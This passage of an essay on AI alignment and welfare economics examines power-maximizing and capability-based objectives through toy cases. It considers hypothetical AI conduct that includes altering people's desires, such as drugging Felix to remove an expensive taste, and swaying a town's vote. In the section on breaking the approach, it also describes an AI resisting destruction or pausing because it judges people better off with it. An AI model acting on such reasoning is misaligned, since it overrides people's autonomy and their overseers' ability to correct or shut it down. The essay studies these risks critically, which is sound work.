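Even without this compromise, actual desires can influence the list of possible goals. Heitzig and Potham expect designers to take that list from language models, which learn from statistics about human goals in general. Changing Viktor's mind would hardly affect those statistics. But if an AI persuaded most old people to stay at home, a model trained a generation later might not treat going out as a possible goal for an 81-year-old. Dworkin's imaginary insurance has a similar weakness.

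### Eight television channels

An AI that counts goals without judging them can also score well on the measure in trivial ways. Suppose Viktor has no television. A set with eight channels would let him attain any of eight goals from his armchair, which counts as 3 bits. The lift would give him only 2 bits, so if the AI could afford just one, it would buy the television.

Heitzig and Potham recognize this kind of distortion, which arises because designers can divide some goals into many more variations than others. One alternative they consider is to count every possible state of the world as a goal, so that nobody has to draw up a list. But somebody still has to decide how finely the AI's model divides the world into states, including whether it distinguishes television channels.

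The power measure gives little weight to misery for the same reason. If the model's states include moods, one of Lena's possible goals is to feel well tomorrow. Suppose she can already attain 8 other goals for certain. Being able to feel well would make it 9 and raise her power from 3 bits to 3.17. But one of the axioms requires every state to satisfy some possible goal, so waking in despair also satisfies one, and being able to attain that goal counts just as much. Heitzig and Potham treat harm as something that reduces people's later power. An injury would do that, but someone who is miserable and can still do everything her neighbour does has lost almost no power.

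The AI would give Lena a drug that she can take or leave rather than make her permanently cheerful, because permanent cheerfulness removes the option of feeling otherwise. The same reasoning might protect Felix's tastes. Suppose he can afford four ways of life and, in each of them, can either keep his love of Burgundy or lose it. He then has 8 possible futures, or 3 bits, but only 4 futures, or 2 bits, if the AI permanently removes the taste. This extension to tastes is a reconstruction, and it needs a model that tracks what people want and counts wanting something as a possible goal, whereas Heitzig and Potham hoped to manage with very little understanding of people's inner lives.

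### A key, a door and a bystander

The experimental evidence for the proposal is slight. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham put a simulated robot and human in a small grid, with a locked door between the human and part of the grid. The robot did not know where the human wanted to go and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

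That is what we would want to happen with Viktor's lift, and nobody told the robot to do it. The result shows that a system can learn to remove an obstacle for its own sake. But the grid contained only one human, so the experiment could not test how the objective divides power among people. The robot also had no way to change what the human wanted, so the experiment could not show whether a system would leave people's minds alone if it could alter them.

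Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, show why an AI that increases power has to consider everybody. They trained assistants to increase one simulated user's influence over the future while a bystander pursued goals on the same grid. The assistants could move boxes that blocked people's way. In 27% to 96% of the layouts, depending on the conditions, the bystander had less influence than when the assistant acted at random. The assistant's goal also made a large difference, even when the layout stayed the same. These experiments don't test Heitzig and Potham's proposal, which measures influence differently.

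Heitzig and Potham call for independent researchers to try to break their approach. One concern is that the AI may come to rely on a model of the world, or a list of goals, that is convenient but inaccurate. Another is that it will probably prevent people from destroying it, because it predicts that they would be less powerful without its help. It would usually let people pause it, but not if it predicted that a pause would harm them too much. People who discovered that such an AI had been changing their desires might therefore be unable to get rid of it.

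### Who writes the list?

A list like Nussbaum's avoids the television problem because it includes health and affiliation but not television channels. It also covers emotions, which gives Lena a better claim to help. But somebody has to decide what belongs on the list, how much of each item is enough and how to weigh the items against each other.

Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, defines value by what adds to people's lasting capability to flourish, and argues that a complete theory must also specify who sets the dimensions, weights and minimum levels, and who can review them. Above the minimum levels, gains of one kind can sometimes offset losses of another, but no amount of entertainment can make up for the loss of a community's basic health. The theory has no equations, because Ruan thinks these choices should be made openly before anyone turns them into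 a formula.

If the public makes these judgments, an AI could try to change the public's views. The town owes Marek 60 a week because it decided that a decent life includes going out five days a week. If an AI persuades the town that two days are enough, he needs only 40 for taxis and 40 for everything else, which is the 80 he has. He then has no claim, even though the buses still have steps.

To do this, the AI has to influence many people instead of one, which is some protection. But it only has to change their opinions about a policy, not make them content with less. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, current systems were already fairly good at changing such opinions. If 52% of the town favours five days, the AI needs to win over only about three voters in a hundred, and although the effect may fade, it will last until the vote.

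Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. If Ida's position dominates Marek's, no choice of positive weights can put him ahead, so the AI could hide the difference only by getting an item removed from the list. A town could also write its list into a constitution and make it hard to amend. But Nussbaum gave land ownership a more prominent place after listening to women in India, and a list fixed before then would have kept the mistake of ranking it too low. As with preferences, recording people's judgments early protects those judgments from the AI but also stops people from correcting them as they learn more.

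Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, would give the decision to users and communities. They want AI to support human flourishing, but they warn that a system with hidden beliefs about the good life could push people towards a narrow set of values and present this as kindness. They want many centres of oversight instead of one, which would at least force the AI to persuade many towns separately, though this might be easy for one system that talks to everybody.

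Letting each person draw up her own list doesn't avoid the difficulty. In *Agency goals, adaptation and capability sets*, Burchardt (2009) considers measuring disadvantage by whether people achieve their own goals, including goals that go beyond their own well-being. She argues that the objection about adapted expectations applies to this measure as strongly as to utilitarianism, and illustrates it with the educational and occupational aspirations of young people in Britain. A boy who never imagined going to university does not fall short of his own goals by leaving school at sixteen. According to LibreTexts, the capability approach sometimes amounts to a desire-fulfilment account of well-being, and then it has to deal with adaptation too.

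### The ability to choose one's own aims

Practical reason, one of the capabilities on Nussbaum's list, seems especially relevant to this problem. She defines it as being able to form an idea of a good life and to think critically about how to live. If being able to form and revise one's aims is itself a capability, an AI that takes it away makes a person worse off by the measure it is supposed to equalize.

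Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, builds a similar idea into welfare economics. Economists have proved that, under ideal conditions, no change to the outcome of a competitive market could make one person better off without making another worse off. The theorem takes people's preferences as given, an assumption that becomes doubtful when AI systems can influence them. Perrier therefore makes a person's welfare depend on three things: what she consumes, the rights that protect her autonomy, and the institutions around her, including how they deal with manipulation. He argues that satisfying an induced preference is worth less to her than satisfying one she formed herself.

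Perrier does not specify how much less induced satisfaction is worth than the ordinary kind, and the answer matters. Suppose the AI uses 10 of Ana and Ben's 100 units to make Ben as easy to satisfy as Ana, but his induced satisfaction counts for only half. The AI can then give Ana 30 of the remaining 90 units and Ben 60, so that each has a welfare of 30, compared with 20 without treatment. The treatment leaves them worse off only if induced satisfaction counts for less than two sevenths of the ordinary kind. If the same 10 units could cut what Ben needs to 0.1 units per unit of welfare, that threshold would fall to one thirty-fifth.

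So a discount protects Ben only until treatment becomes cheap enough. Perrier's model also allows for rights that institutions hold fixed and nobody may trade against goods, and a right to form one's own aims could be one of them. Nussbaum's minimum level for practical reason has the same effect. A fixed minimum guards against engineered contentment better than a discount does, because it holds however cheap treatment becomes.

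It is less obvious that Felix falls below the minimum. After the AI drugs him, he can still think about how to live, read books about wine and change his mind about many things. He has lost one taste but still has the ability to choose his aims. A capability theorist could reply that an ability means little if somebody else controls the results. If somebody intercepts and replaces a man's postal vote, he does not have the vote, even though he can still fill in a ballot paper.

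Ruan describes a subtler loss, in which an AI serves a person's stated aim while gradually reducing her capacity to revise it. Ruan thinks it matters that people can refuse, leave and change their ends. This suggests asking what the AI would do if a person began to want something else, for example if Felix's love of Burgundy started to come back. If the AI would let it return, Felix has kept some control over his aims, even though the AI wronged him, but if it would quietly treat him again, he has no control over his aims about wine.

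Schooling also changes what people want, often without their consent. But a girl who has learned to read and argue is usually better able to question what her teachers told her, while a treatment whose effects Felix cannot undo leaves him less able to question his new tastes. This difference explains why practical reason can require a school in Rosa's village and rule out what the AI did to Felix, though it doesn't settle every case, since some schools teach children never to ask questions.

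Nora is no freer than Felix to revise her aims, even though the welfare-equalizing AI has never changed her. It has had no reason to, because all she wants is a library card and a vegetable plot. If she fell in love with opera, her tastes would become expensive to satisfy, and the AI would have a reason to change her back. She has never tried to revise her aims, so she may never find this out. An inspector would have to learn what the AI would do if she changed, because examining everything she owns, feels and wants now would not reveal it.
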